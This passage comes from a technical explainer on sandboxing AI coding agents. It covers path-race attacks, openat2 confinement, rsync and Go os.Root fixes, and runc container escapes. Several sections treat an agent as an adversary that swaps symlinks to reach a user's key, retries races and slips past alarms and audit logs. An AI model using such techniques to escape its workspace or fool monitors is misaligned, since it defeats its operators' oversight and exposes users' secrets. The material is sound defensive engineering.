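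Janus performed the check and the kernel granted access later, so the two steps were not atomic. The calling process was put to sleep during the check, but other processes and other threads of the same program could still change things.

A monitor of this kind is vulnerable to two races. The first occurs because the program passes the kernel a pointer to the path in the program's own memory, so another thread can rewrite the path after the monitor reads it and before the kernel does. The monitor can prevent this by making sure the kernel uses the same copy that the monitor checked. The second race remains, as in any check-then-use design, because the directory tree can change between the check and the use so that the same path leads to a different file.

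Janus also had trouble predicting where a path led. Its developers first canonicalized paths in the monitor and got it wrong, because a monitored program can have a different root directory from its monitor, and some entries in `/proc` lead to different places depending on which process looks them up. They eventually had the kernel canonicalize paths on behalf of the monitored program. Garfinkel strongly advised against copying the operating system's logic or state. A mistake of this sort in another part of Janus went unnoticed through several years of use and review by experienced Unix programmers.

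*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that similar races affected three other systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, and could defeat both their restrictions and their audit records.

A race can make audit logs wrong, which matters because operators often rely on them to find out what an agent did. If a monitor records the path it inspected but the kernel opens a different file, the log will contain a harmless-looking read of `/work/notes.txt`, and an investigator would have no reason to look further. A log that identifies the file the kernel actually opened would be more reliable.

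### How small chances add up

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A race that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
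|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

In Dean and Hu's FreeBSD test, the attack succeeded about once in 71,000 attempts. Their million attempts took about 13 hours, so it succeeded roughly once an hour, and an attacker who wants to read one credential needs only one success.

Repetition can help either side. Dean and Hu's defence required the attacker to win 15 races in a single attempt, so the chance of success was the product of 15 small probabilities. But the attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to work.

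The formula can overstate the danger when attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of having the flaw, and each attempt on a machine with the flaw succeeds 1 time in 500. The first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall. A thousand attempts have a 43% chance of success, rather than the 63% the formula gives, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50% because the attack cannot work on a machine without the flaw.

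A fixed probability of success understates the danger when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Dean and Hu saw no successes in their first experiments on the single-processor Linux and FreeBSD machines. The successes in their table came after they adjusted the test program to suit its target, so the probability depended on the program as well as the machine. An agent that reads the result of each attempt before making the next can improve in a similar way, whereas a fixed script has the same odds each time.

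A limit on attempts can reduce the risk. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a cap of 20 attempts holds the total risk to about 2%. But if the cap resets each session, 50 sessions allow 1,000 attempts and raise the risk to 63%. The effect of a limit also depends on how the vulnerable program is started. Dean and Hu's attacking program could start it any number of times. An agent's built-in file tool runs only when the model calls it, so a limit on tool calls also limits attempts against that tool. It would not limit attempts against a vulnerable program that a shell command can start without further tool calls.

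An alarm can be more effective than a cap. Suppose each failed attempt has probability *d* of raising an alarm that stops the agent for good. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped will succeed with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* at 1 in 1,000, an alarm that detects one failure in ten reduces the eventual chance of success from near certainty to about 1%. An alarm that detects one failure in a hundred reduces it to about 9%.

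In practice, *d* may be low. A swap that comes too early produces a refusal, which the file tool can report, but one that comes too late results in an ordinary, permitted read of a workspace file, and the tool detects nothing. Agents doing honest work also often ask for files they aren't allowed to access, so an operator who stopped every session at the first refusal would soon turn the alarm off. An alarm that only writes to a log for later review does not change the odds of the first escape.

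### Whom a difficult race keeps out

Developers sometimes argue that a race is too hard to win in practice to deserve much effort, and there is evidence for this. Dean and Hu were surprised by how rarely they won the race on a single processor. Tsafrir and colleagues quote a 2005 paper that called these flaws hard to exploit because the window between the check and the use usually lasts only milliseconds.

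The reply is right about a hostile repository whose code nobody has run, because its files cannot change themselves between a check and a use. It is also reasonable for accidents, such as a build tool renaming a directory at a bad moment, and for a fixed script that stops after a few attempts.

A low chance of winning the race does not protect against a process that can keep changing the workspace while it prompts the victim to try again, or against an agent that can investigate why it failed. None of the papers from 1996 to 2009 tested an AI agent, so they do not establish how often one would succeed. They do show that a low success rate in one experiment is a poor guide to what a better attacker will achieve. Dean and Hu estimated that an attack had a chance below 10^−15 of succeeding, and Tsafrir and colleagues estimated that one would take decades, but other researchers had defeated each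 defence by the following year.

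## Opening files relative to a directory handle

A confinement race requires two lookups of the same path, one to check it and one to open the file. With capability-relative resolution, the program specifies which directory the lookup must stay in, and the kernel enforces that limit as it finds the file, so only one lookup is needed.

The name comes from research on operating systems, where a capability is a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. A directory handle can play that role. If Ana's file tool worked this way, it would go through four steps:

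1. Before the agent runs anything, the tool opens `/work` and keeps the directory handle.
2. When the agent asks for `notes.txt`, the tool gives the kernel the handle, the relative path and a flag that forbids leaving the directory.
3. The kernel looks up each component in turn, starting from the handle. It returns an error as soon as a step would lead out of `/work`, whether through `..`, a symlink or a magic link.
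4. If the lookup succeeds, the kernel returns a file descriptor. The tool reads the file, checks its size and does everything else through that descriptor.

On Linux the system call is `openat2` and the flag is `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.

Suppose one of the agent's commands replaces `notes.txt` with a symlink to Ana's key. If this happens before the kernel reaches that name, the kernel finds the link and refuses to open it; otherwise, the kernel already has the original notes. The tool never approves a path before opening it. Dean and Hu's proof that extra checks cannot remove a race assumes that no single call both makes the check and returns a fixed reference to the file. `openat2` does both when the check is whether a path stays inside a directory. Repeated attempts therefore don't help the agent unless the kernel's own code has a bug.

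`RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects absolute paths, so the tool must still remove `/work/` from a request for `/work/notes.txt` before opening the file. A mistake in this step could open the wrong file in the workspace, but not a file outside it, because the kernel applies the restriction to whatever path it receives.

`openat2` also makes new files easier to handle, because a program can look up the parent directories and create the file in the same call. If the call fails, the program has no descriptor to write to. When Cursor's canonicalization failed on some paths, the editor wrote to the unchecked path. A program using `openat2` would repeat that mistake only if it responded to the error by opening the path in the ordinary way.

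### One request, three designs

In the table below, the agent asks to read `/work/notes.txt`. The text check normalizes the path and compares it with `/work`. The canonical check also follows symlinks, then opens the resulting path by name.

| What is at `/work/notes.txt` | Text check, then open | Canonical check, then open | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file | Opens the notes | Opens the notes | Opens the notes |
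| A symlink to Ana's key | Opens the key | Refuses | Refuses |
| An ordinary file that a command replaces with a symlink to the key during the request | Can open the key | Can open the key | Opens the notes or refuses |
| A symlink that holds the absolute path `/work/build/v2/out.log` | Opens the log | Opens the log | Refuses |
| A hard link to the inode of Ana's key | Opens the key | Opens the key | Opens the key |

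The third row shows the reason to use `openat2`, and the fourth shows a drawback. An absolute symlink restarts the lookup at the machine's root directory, which is outside `/work`, so the kernel refuses even though the rest of the path would lead back in. A project that contains absolute symlinks to its own files will therefore produce errors. Sarai's *resolve_test.c*, part of the kernel's automated tests, requires the same refusal for a relative path that leaves the starting directory and immediately returns.

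### From Capsicum to openat2

The idea reached Linux from Capsicum, a security framework for FreeBSD. A process in Capsicum's capability mode cannot open files by absolute path and has to start from handles it already holds. In 2014 David Drysdale of Google, who was adapting Capsicum for Linux, proposed one part of it as a flag named `O_BENEATH`, which would restrict a single open call to files below a given directory. Al Viro proposed a variant, `AT_NO_JUMPS`, in 2017. Sarai revived Viro's proposal in 2018 and, in line with the earlier discussion, split it into several flags that callers can combine. Linux 5.6 added the result as `openat2`.

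Sarai made `openat2` a new system call because `openat` ignores flags it does not recognize. If a program requested confinement through `openat` on an older kernel, the kernel would open the file without restriction and report success. `openat2` returns an error for an unknown flag.

FreeBSD had its own `O_BENEATH`, but according to the Linux man-pages, a bug made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which copies the behaviour of the Linux flag.

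The hardest part of the design was handling the component `..`. A lookup that only descends into subdirectories cannot leave the tree except through a mount or a magic link, but one that follows `..` can climb out. The kernel normally prevents this by stopping the upward walk when it reaches the starting directory. However, if another process moves the directory that the kernel has reached, the route upward may no longer pass through the starting directory. The older `chroot` call, which gives a process a different root directory, has this weakness.

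Sarai at first refused every `..`, then found a way to allow it. At the start of a lookup, the kernel records two counters, one that changes when any process renames something and one that changes with every mount. After each `..`, it checks whether either counter has changed. If neither has, nothing has moved and the step is safe. If either had changed, the August 2019 version of the patches checked whether the lookup was still below the starting directory. Linux now returns an error meaning that it could not rule out an escape, and the caller may try again.

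The kernel makes this comparison at every `..`, not just at the end, because a lookup that left the directory before a final check could still reveal something about the files outside. Sarai tested the patches against an attack of this kind for several days on several machines and saw no escape. He wrote that this was not proof, and that the case for the design rested on both the test and the reasoning.

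### What each flag forbids

The older flag `O_NOFOLLOW` makes an open fail if the path's last component is a symlink. Sarai's 2019 slides, *Securing Path Resolution*, explain that the flag ignores symlinks in the middle of the path, and that a program that checks the middle components itself brings back the race. The flags of `openat2` apply to every component during the lookup itself.

The next table shows what each flag does on its own when a program tries to open `shared/key.txt` relative to a handle for `/work`. As before, `shared` is a symlink to `/home/ana`.

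| Flag | Rule | Result for `shared/key.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| `O_NOFOLLOW` | Refuse if the last component is a symlink | Opens the key, because the symlink is not the last component |
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuse any step that leaves the starting directory, and any absolute path or absolute symlink | Refuses |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treat the starting directory as `/`, for `..` and for absolute paths and symlinks | Looks for `/work/home/ana/key.txt` and finds nothing |
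| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuse every symlink, including magic links | Refuses |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Refuse magic links only | Opens the key |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuse to cross a mount in either direction | Opens the key if `/work` and `/home` are on the same mount |

`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits container software because it resolves a container's absolute symlinks within that container, as intended. A coding agent's workspace is part of the host's file tree, where an absolute symlink refers to a path on the host, so `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is the better match.

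The last two flags do not confine a lookup by themselves, but they can strengthen a lookup that is already confined. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks magic links too, but the Linux man-pages warn that this may change and advise programs that depend on it to add `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly. They also caution against banning all symlinks or all mounts without a specific security reason, since both are common and banning them may break a working system.

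### rsync and the operations that are not opens

`openat2` only opens files. The system calls that rename, delete or create files, or change their permissions, have no equivalent flags. A program can work around this by opening the parent directory with `openat2`, then passing that handle and the last name in the path to the other call. A single ordinary name contains no directories for anyone to replace. It may be a symlink, though, so the call has to act on the link and not on its target.

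rsync, a widely used program for copying files between machines, needed several rounds of fixes to do this everywhere. It can run as a server that offers chosen directories, called modules. By default the server uses `chroot` to make the module its root directory. Administrators can turn that off, and rsync's own code then has to keep each path inside the module.

In that mode, the server checked the directories along a path and then opened the file by name. Between the two steps, a local user who could write to a module could replace a parent directory with a symlink, and then read or overwrite files elsewhere with the server's rights. Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.4.3 released*, lists this flaw as CVE-2026-29518, with a severity of 7.3. rsync already had a safer function for opening files, which its developers had added for an earlier flaw, but the server did not use it in this mode until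 version 3.4.3, released in May 2026.

Tridgell then audited the rest of the program and found the same race in eleven other system calls, including those that rename, delete, create directories and change permissions. The earlier fixes were based on the assumption that only opening a file was dangerous. Version 3.4.3 also fixes this second flaw, CVE-2026-43619, by making each of those calls through a handle to the parent directory, which the kernel opens under confinement.

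The safer function refused every symlink, so updates failed for people who had legitimate symlinks to directories on the receiving machine. According to *NEWS for rsync 3.4.3 (20 May 2026)*, reproduced by Dulaunoy (2026), rsync now uses `RESOLVE_BENEATH` with `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` on Linux, and the equivalent flag on FreeBSD 13 and macOS 15, so it can follow symlinks that stay inside the directory. OpenBSD, NetBSD, Solaris and Cygwin have no such flag, so rsync still refuses every symlink there and those updates still fail.

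Three months later, Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*, announced the results of a wider audit. By a rough count of the list that FreeBSD published, 13 of the 33 flaws involved a path or symlink that could lead rsync out of the directory it was meant to stay in. They include:

- CVE-2026-53785, in which rsync created missing parent directories by their full path and without confinement.
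- CVE-2026-53797, in which it opened each file it was sending by path and relied on `O_NOFOLLOW`, which left every earlier component unprotected.
- CVE-2026-53795, in which an absolute path for temporary files turned off the confinement of renames and links.

Version 3.5.0 also fixed a flaw in `rrsync`, a wrapper that limits remote users to one directory. `rrsync` had checked a path first and used it later, so a user could swap in a symlink between the two steps and read or write outside that directory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53783* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.6.

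Some paths come from the person running rsync, such as the location of a password file, and may legitimately lead anywhere, so no starting directory can confine them. According to the release notes in Yocto Project's *rsync* (2026), rsync instead opens these paths one component at a time and follows a symlink only if it belongs to the administrator or to the user that rsync is running as. This keeps one user from redirecting another user's rsync with a symlink. It would not help Ana, because any symlink her agent creates belongs to her account.

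The rsync developers had a sound method by May and still found unprotected calls in August. The method protects only the calls that use it, and an old program can have dozens that do not. An agent's file tool is much smaller than rsync, and its developers can avoid path-based calls from the beginning. For each of the 33 fixes, the rsync developers also added a test that fails on the old code, which should make it harder for a later change to reintroduce a flaw.

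### Libraries that resolve paths safely

Few programs call `openat2` directly. The standard C library on Linux still has no function for it, and Sarai considers it difficult to use correctly. He wrote a library, libpathrs, that wraps the call in simpler functions and emulates `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` on kernels that lack it. Programmers have to change their code to use libpathrs because it works with handles, and they are used to passing paths as text.

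Container software written in Go has long used the `filepath-securejoin` library, which resolved symlinks within the program. Sarai blamed this approach for many possible races. The library's documentation now also describes functions that return an open file and use `openat2` where the kernel has it. They also guard against a false `/proc`, because someone who controls what is mounted there can mislead a program that relies on it.

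Go's standard library has included its own interface, `os.Root`, since version 1.24. A program opens a directory as a `Root` and then uses its methods to read, create or delete files below that directory. Unlike libpathrs, `os.Root` opens each component of the path separately, which its developers describe in Go's issue tracker as the best they can do with the standard Unix calls. In March 2025, neild requested in *os* (2025) that it use `openat2` instead. In April 2026, Neil wrote in the discussion *Should functions to safely handle paths, as in libpathrs, be in std?* that `os.Root` supported, as far as he knew, every file operation in Go's `os` package, but did not always use the fastest calls available.

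Because `os.Root` does the walk itself, its safety depends on its developers knowing exactly how each older system call behaves. They fixed four escapes in 2025 and 2026:

- CVE-2025-22873: The code mishandled a path that ended in `..` and a slash. A program could open the root's parent directory, but not the files in it or anything higher up. Go 1.24.3 returns an error instead.
- CVE-2026-27139: After listing a directory, a program could ask for details of an entry, and Go looked the entry up again by path. If someone had replaced the directory with a symlink, the program received the size, permissions and modification time of an outside file, as Go's *os* explains. The flaw did not allow reading or writing.
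- CVE-2026-32282: Go told Linux not to follow a symlink when changing a file's permissions. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026), the system call silently ignored that instruction, so a well-timed swap could change the permissions of an outside file. Versions 1.26.2 and 1.25.9 use a newer call where the kernel has one.
- CVE-2026-39822: On Unix systems, `os.Root` followed a final symlink out of the root if the path ended in a slash, as reported in Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026). The fix, in versions 1.26.5 and 1.25.12, came with tests that compare many `os.Root` operations with their ordinary equivalents.

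`openat2` would probably have prevented the last of these, because the kernel would have interpreted the slash and applied the limit in the same lookup. It would not have been enough to prevent the permissions flaw, which arose in a different system call. The flaw in directory listings is a check-then-use bug in a library written to eliminate such bugs.

The protection also varies by platform. Neil warns that `os.Root` remains open to races in Go programs compiled to run on Node.js, where it has no directory handles to work with. On Linux, `os.Root` ignores bind mounts by design, and Go's documentation says that it also does not block special files in `/proc` or device files.

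The Rust library cap-std replaces functions that accept any path with methods on an open directory. A commenter on Neil's article called it the most popular library of its kind. It is not meant to sandbox untrusted Rust code, because such code could call the ordinary file functions.

These libraries all protect a trusted program, such as an agent's file tool, from being tricked into opening the wrong file. They do not restrict the agent's shell commands, which make their own system calls. To confine those commands, the operating system has to block the ordinary file-opening calls, as Capsicum does, or limit which files they can open, as Landlock does on Linux.

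WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly programs that run outside a browser, lets a program reach files only through directory handles that its host supplies. Even untrusted code therefore has to resolve paths relative to those handles. But the host has to enforce this limit correctly, and Neil notes that not every implementation fully does.

### What a lost race costs now

A process that keeps renaming directories can still disturb an `openat2` lookup, but the caller gets an error instead of the wrong file. The developers of runc, which Docker and many other tools use to start containers, adopted `openat2` more widely in November 2025 while fixing three container escapes, and learned how often these errors occur in practice.

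The kernel returned its "try again" error whenever a rename or mount coincided with a step through `..`. runc tried each operation up to 32 times and then gave up, because a hostile container could otherwise have kept it retrying forever. Some vendors with early copies of the patches found that containers on busy machines occasionally failed to start, with a message about a possible attack.

Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, put the worst-case failure rate at about 3%. He measured it on his laptop while all 16 processor cores renamed files as fast as they could, and expected a lower rate on production systems. A further patch raised the number of retries and then kept retrying until a time limit. With it he could not produce the error in over 50,000 tests, and some vendors reported a failure rate of effectively zero after three or four days of heavy load. In each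 of these failures a container did not start, and none was an escape.

More retries helped so much because a lookup fails only if every attempt fails. If the 3% applies to a single lookup and the attempts are independent, each attempt failed about 90% of the time, because 0.9^32 is roughly 0.03. Doubling the limit to 64 would reduce the failure rate to about 0.1%, and 128 attempts would reduce it to about one in a million. Dean and Hu's defence also relied on repetition, but it let the attacker in if every round failed, whereas the program reports an error if every `openat2` attempt fails.

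An agent could exploit this to make its own file tool fail, which would inconvenience Ana but not expose her key. The greater danger is that a developer will treat the error as a fault and work around it by falling back to an ordinary open. The error is also not proof of an attack, since a large build that renames many directories can cause it.

### Gaps that remain

None of the `openat2` flags protects against hard links, so the operator has to make sure that `/work` contains no hard link to an outside file when the work begins, and that no process with access to outside files creates one later.

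Mounts inside the workspace are a similar problem. If someone has bind-mounted Ana's home directory at `/work/data`, a lookup under `RESOLVE_BENEATH` can enter it. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` would block that lookup, but it would also block lookups into mounts that the operator put there on purpose, such as a shared cache of downloaded packages. A tool could keep a separate handle for each allowed mount and use the flag with every handle.

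The kernel also accepts whatever starting directory the caller chooses. In the Codex and Cursor flaws where the model could choose the root, `openat2` would have confined the model only to the root it chose. Similarly, if a shell command inherits a handle to `/home/ana`, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would only keep lookups from that handle within Ana's home directory. Programs can mark a handle so that the kernel closes it when they start another program, but they have to do this for every handle the other program should not receive.

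Much of the remaining risk comes from code that turns a handle back into a path. Suppose Ana's file tool opens a source file safely and then runs a separate formatter on it. Most formatters take a path. If the tool passes one, the formatter looks it up again without the original restriction, which reintroduces the race. The tool can avoid this by piping the contents to the formatter and writing the result through its own descriptor.

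Sometimes a program has no good alternative to using a magic link in `/proc`. On kernels without the newer permissions call, for example, Go's fix for CVE-2026-32282 opens the file and then refers to it through its magic link. Renaming directories cannot redirect the link, but the program now depends on `/proc` being genuine. Sarai pointed out that a process can also use a magic link to reopen a file with greater access than the original descriptor had, for example to write to a file that it had opened only for reading. His early patches restricted this, but he removed the restriction from the `openat2` series in October 2019 because other system calls needed the same treatment and he did not want to delay the rest of the series.

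## Container escapes through symlinks, mounts and /proc

A container's file tree usually comes from an image, a packaged copy of a program and the files it needs. Containers are appealing for confining an agent because processes inside have no ordinary path to the files of the host, the machine that runs the container. However, the program that first builds the container's file tree runs with the host administrator's rights and works in directories whose contents the image's author chose.

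That program is the container runtime. Docker, Podman and containerd manage images and containers and leave the low-level work to a runtime, usually runc, though crun and youki do the same job. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, relies on the same runtimes. Starting a container with runc takes roughly five steps:

1. runc takes the unpacked image as the container's future root directory.
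2. It mounts other things into that tree, including `/proc`, a `/dev` directory with basic devices, and any volumes, which are directories that the container shares with the host or with other containers.
3. It switches to the new root directory, after which no ordinary path leads to the host's files.
4. It hides or write-protects the parts of `/proc` that affect the whole machine, and writes kernel settings and security labels.
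5. It gives up its extra rights and starts the container's program.

Before runc switches to the container's root directory, a symlink can redirect it to any file on the host. After the switch, the host's files are out of reach, but `/proc` still contains settings for the kernel, which the host shares with all its containers. Writing to some of these settings can crash the machine, and writing to others can make the kernel run a program as root on the host, which is a container escape.

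runc cannot avoid the danger by giving up its rights first, as Borisov and colleagues advised for setuid programs, because mounting and changing kernel settings require them. It also faces a stronger adversary than an agent's file tool does. The author of an image decides what is at `/dev` and `/proc` before runc gets there. If two containers share a volume, a process in one can rearrange the files in it while runc is preparing the other.

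### Escapes from 2018 to 2024

Kubernetes lets a container mount one subdirectory of a volume instead of the whole volume. CVE-2017-1002101, disclosed in March 2018, arose because Kubernetes did not check that this subdirectory was in the volume. A container that could write to the volume could put a symlink in place of the subdirectory. Kubernetes followed the link on the host and mounted the directory it led to, which let the container read and write host files. The fix checks that the subdirectory is in the volume, opens it one component at a time without following symlinks, and mounts it through the resulting handle.

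CVE-2019-5736, disclosed in February 2019, was a flaw in runc, which enters a container to start processes in it. While runc was inside, the container's `/proc` had a magic link to runc's program file on the host, which runc's developers had assumed the container could not reach. A malicious container with root rights could use the link to overwrite that file, and its code would run as root on the host the next time anyone used runc. runc now runs from a protected copy of itself, so the link no longer leads to the original.

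That May, Sarai disclosed CVE-2018-15664 in `docker cp`, the command that copies files between a host and a container. Docker resolved a path inside the container's tree, then accessed the resulting path as root. Between the two steps, a process in the container could swap in a symlink and gain read and write access to the host's files. After the fix, the copying process switches its root directory to the container's before it copies anything.

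In May 2021, runc turned out to have the same flaw in its handling of mounts (CVE-2021-30465), which GitHub rates as high severity. runc resolved a mount's destination and then mounted by path, so a well-timed swap could put the mount outside the container's root directory. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Opencontainers/Runc package*, an attacker had to be able to create several containers with a fairly specific mount configuration. The fix opens the destination, checks that the handle refers to a location inside the container, and mounts through the handle.

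Four months later, Kubernetes had to repair its own fix from 2018. That fix opened the subdirectory safely and then gave the standard `mount` program a magic link to the open handle. But `mount` canonicalizes paths by default, so it turned the magic link back into an ordinary path and mounted whatever was there by then, which reintroduced the race. Kubernetes fixed this flaw, CVE-2021-25741, by using a `mount` option that turns off canonicalization.

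Exploiting CVE-2024-21626, disclosed in January 2024, did not require a race condition. Versions of runc up to 1.1.11 left a handle to a host directory open while starting a container's program. According to GitLab, the new process could then have its working directory on the host's filesystem, where relative paths lead to host files. Version 1.1.12 closes such handles before the program starts and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

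### Three runc flaws in November 2025

On November 5, 2025, runc's developers released fixes for three flaws, each of which allowed a full container escape. Sarai, a runc maintainer, rated the severity of each at 7.3 out of 10. He warned that he had assessed them for runc alone, and that they would probably score much higher in an analysis of Docker or Kubernetes.

CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc hides sensitive files in `/proc`. It covers each one with a bind mount of the container's `/dev/null`, a device that always reads as empty, but it assumed that `/dev/null` was the real device. If an attacker replaced `/dev/null` with a symlink to another file in `/proc`, runc mounted that file instead, and the container could write to it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), nearly every container manager asks runc to hide these files, so runc almost always performed the faulty step.

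Lei Wang of Huawei found this flaw. Li Fubang, another developer, then noticed that if `/dev/null` was deleted, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive files uncovered. Ignoring a missing file had once been sensible, since a configuration may ask runc to hide files that some systems don't have, but nobody had considered that the missing file might be `/dev/null` itself. This variant reveals information about the host but does not allow an escape, because runc protects the most dangerous files with read-only mounts instead. With the fix, runc checks that the file it uses as a cover is the null device, and it ignores a missing file only if that is the file it was asked to hide.

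CVE-2025-52565 is a similar mistake in how runc sets up the container's terminal. runc mounts the terminal's device file at `/dev/console`, but it did not check well enough whether someone had replaced that file with a symlink. It does this before hiding or write-protecting anything in `/proc`, so the symlink could give the container write access to a file there that should be protected.

According to OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025), Linux has had a way to avoid this since 2017, when Sarai added a call that obtains the container's end of the terminal from a handle instead of a path. LXC, another container system, adopted the call almost immediately. runc's developers thought it impractical for their design, which leaves no process running to supervise the container, and adopted it only while fixing this flaw. They also added an automated check that rejects any use of Go's `os.Create` in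 runc's code, because that function follows symlinks and empties the file it finds.

### Why "a procfs file" was too weak a test

The third flaw, CVE-2025-52881, goes back to 2019. When runc starts a container, it writes a security label to a file in `/proc`. The label determines which restrictions AppArmor or SELinux, two security systems in the Linux kernel, will apply. Fluid Attacks' *Race condition In github.com/opencontainers/runc/libcontainer* describes an earlier flaw, CVE-2019-19921, in which an image's `/proc` was a symlink into a volume shared with another container. runc could then write the label to an ordinary file, where it had no effect, so the container ran without the restrictions.

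runc's developers responded by checking that the file belonged to procfs, the filesystem that the kernel provides at `/proc`. This ruled out ordinary files but not the wrong file in procfs. Some procfs files accept a write and do nothing with it, so an attacker who redirected the write to one of those could pass the check and still lose the label. For an agent's file tool, it is enough to know that a file is in `/work`, because the agent may use any file there. runc needed one particular file, and the check confirmed only which filesystem the file was in.

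OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) reports that the problem affected everything runc wrote to `/proc`, not only labels. Even harmless text could crash the host if it reached the wrong file. runc also writes kernel settings taken from the container's configuration, and an attacker who redirected one of those writes could plausibly gain a full escape.

Sarai recalls that the developers had discussed such an attack at conferences, as future work, and were building a more thorough defence when Li Fubang and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker independently reported the flaw.

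That history partly explains why the release contained more than 20 patches. The advisories for the three flaws list 25 patches in total, 16 of which apply to CVE-2025-52881. runc wrote to `/proc` from several parts of its code, including those for AppArmor labels, SELinux labels and kernel settings, and each part needed a lookup that identifies the exact file. The developers also had to extend the `filepath-securejoin` library, use handles instead of paths for mount destinations, and patch a separate SELinux library. Many of the changes served more than one fix, so Sarai advised vendors to apply the whole set. An audit of runc's other writes found none that were exploitable.

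Some of the stricter rules broke harmless images. runc began to refuse mount destinations that were symlinks to nonexistent paths. After several vendors reported failures, Sarai wrote a late patch that restored support for these destinations.

### What helped before the patches

User namespaces give a container its own set of user IDs, so root inside the container can be an unprivileged user on the host. Ordinary file permissions then stop that user from writing to sensitive `/proc` files. Running the container's program as a non-root user has a similar effect, provided the program cannot regain root privileges. In a rootless container, runc itself also runs as an unprivileged user on the host.

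| Measure | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace without the host's root user | Blocks the most serious effects | Blocks the most serious effects | Not a listed mitigation |
| Non-root user in the container | Blocks writes to the sensitive files | Blocks writes to the sensitive files | Not a listed mitigation |
| Rootless container | Limits the damage further | Limits the damage further | Prevents the gain in rights |
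| Default AppArmor profile | Blocks the attack on its own | Does not help | Does not stop redirected writes |
| Default SELinux policy | Helps little | Blocks the attack on its own | Probably does not stop redirected writes |

The last column differs because in CVE-2025-52881 runc itself does the harmful writing. Restrictions on the container's user do not apply to runc, which normally has the host administrator's rights. In a rootless container they do apply, so runc cannot write to those files.

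AppArmor and SELinux appear to offer some protection against the other two flaws, but CVE-2025-52881 could remove the label that this protection depends on, so operators could not rely on them as an independent second layer.

Even with user namespaces, an attacker exploiting CVE-2025-52565 might still mount host directories in the container, including some inside directories that other users cannot enter, according to OSV. Only the permissions on the files themselves would then protect them.

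Sarai contacted the developers of other runtimes before publication. Both youki and crun appeared to have similar flaws, and their developers prepared fixes to release at the same time. LXC seemed to have some of the same bugs, but its developers regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure, so they do not treat an escape from one as a security flaw.

Sarai called LXC's policy understandable, and runc's own guidance is similar. The advisory that GitLab carries recommends user namespaces for everyone and says that running an untrusted program safely with root rights is very difficult, perhaps impossible. Anyone confining an agent, even with runc, would do well to adopt LXC's view, which in practice means that an agent with root rights in a container should not also be root on the host.

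### More flaws of the same kind in 2026

In May 2026, Docker disclosed two new races in `docker cp`, seven years after it had fixed CVE-2018-15664 in the same command. Both occur while Docker prepares a container's volumes for a copy. In CVE-2026-41568, Docker resolved a volume's mount point and then created a file or directory there by name. According to OSV's *GHSA-vp62-88p7-qqf5* (2026), a process in the container could swap in a symlink between those two steps and make Docker create an empty file or directory anywhere on the host. This gives no access to existing files, but it can stop important services from starting. Docker now creates these files and directories through Go's `os.Root`, which keeps them inside the container's tree even if a symlink is swapped in.

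*CVE-2026-42306* describes a race one step later, when Docker attaches the volume. A swap at that point can mount the volume over a host path until the copy finishes, and anything written there in the meantime remains. The severity scores are 6.1 for the first race and 7.2 for this one.

*CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026), announced in June, describes a runc flaw that attackers could exploit without a race condition. If an image's `/dev` was a symlink instead of the expected directory, part of runc's setup code followed it to a host directory, where it could create a few symlinks with fixed names or delete a file called `ptmx`. Sarai rated the severity at only 3.3 because an attacker could choose neither the links' names nor their targets. Docker users were safe because Docker, unlike Podman and containerd, puts a read-only layer over the image that hides the malicious link.

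An unreleased Anthropic model had also found the flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc* describes a small oversight: runc prepared `/dev` with lookups confined to the container's root, but the next two functions went back to ordinary paths. Both the model and the security firm that reviewed its report rated the flaw as high severity, partly because they believed it could break terminals across the host. Sarai's advisory explains that it could not, because runc stops with an error before it reaches the faulty code in that case.

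crun had a similar flaw. As OSV's *CVE-2026-47766* (2026) records, it opened an image's `/dev` without refusing a symlink, until version 1.28.

Also in June, Karp (2026), in *[containerd] Patch releases*, announced fixes for two flaws in how containerd restores a container from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. In CVE-2026-53489, containerd restored a log file without checking whether its path was a symlink, so someone who read the container's log could receive the contents of a host file. In CVE-2026-53492, containerd trusted notes in the checkpoint about which devices and host mounts the container should have. This second flaw was exploitable only on machines with the relevant device feature turned on. Codex and Cursor made the same mistake when they let the model choose the sandbox's root, because in each case an untrusted party helped define the boundary.

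Nine people or teams independently reported the log flaw, including a Google team using Gemini and an Anthropic team using Claude. The number of reports suggests that simple link errors in popular software have become easy to find.

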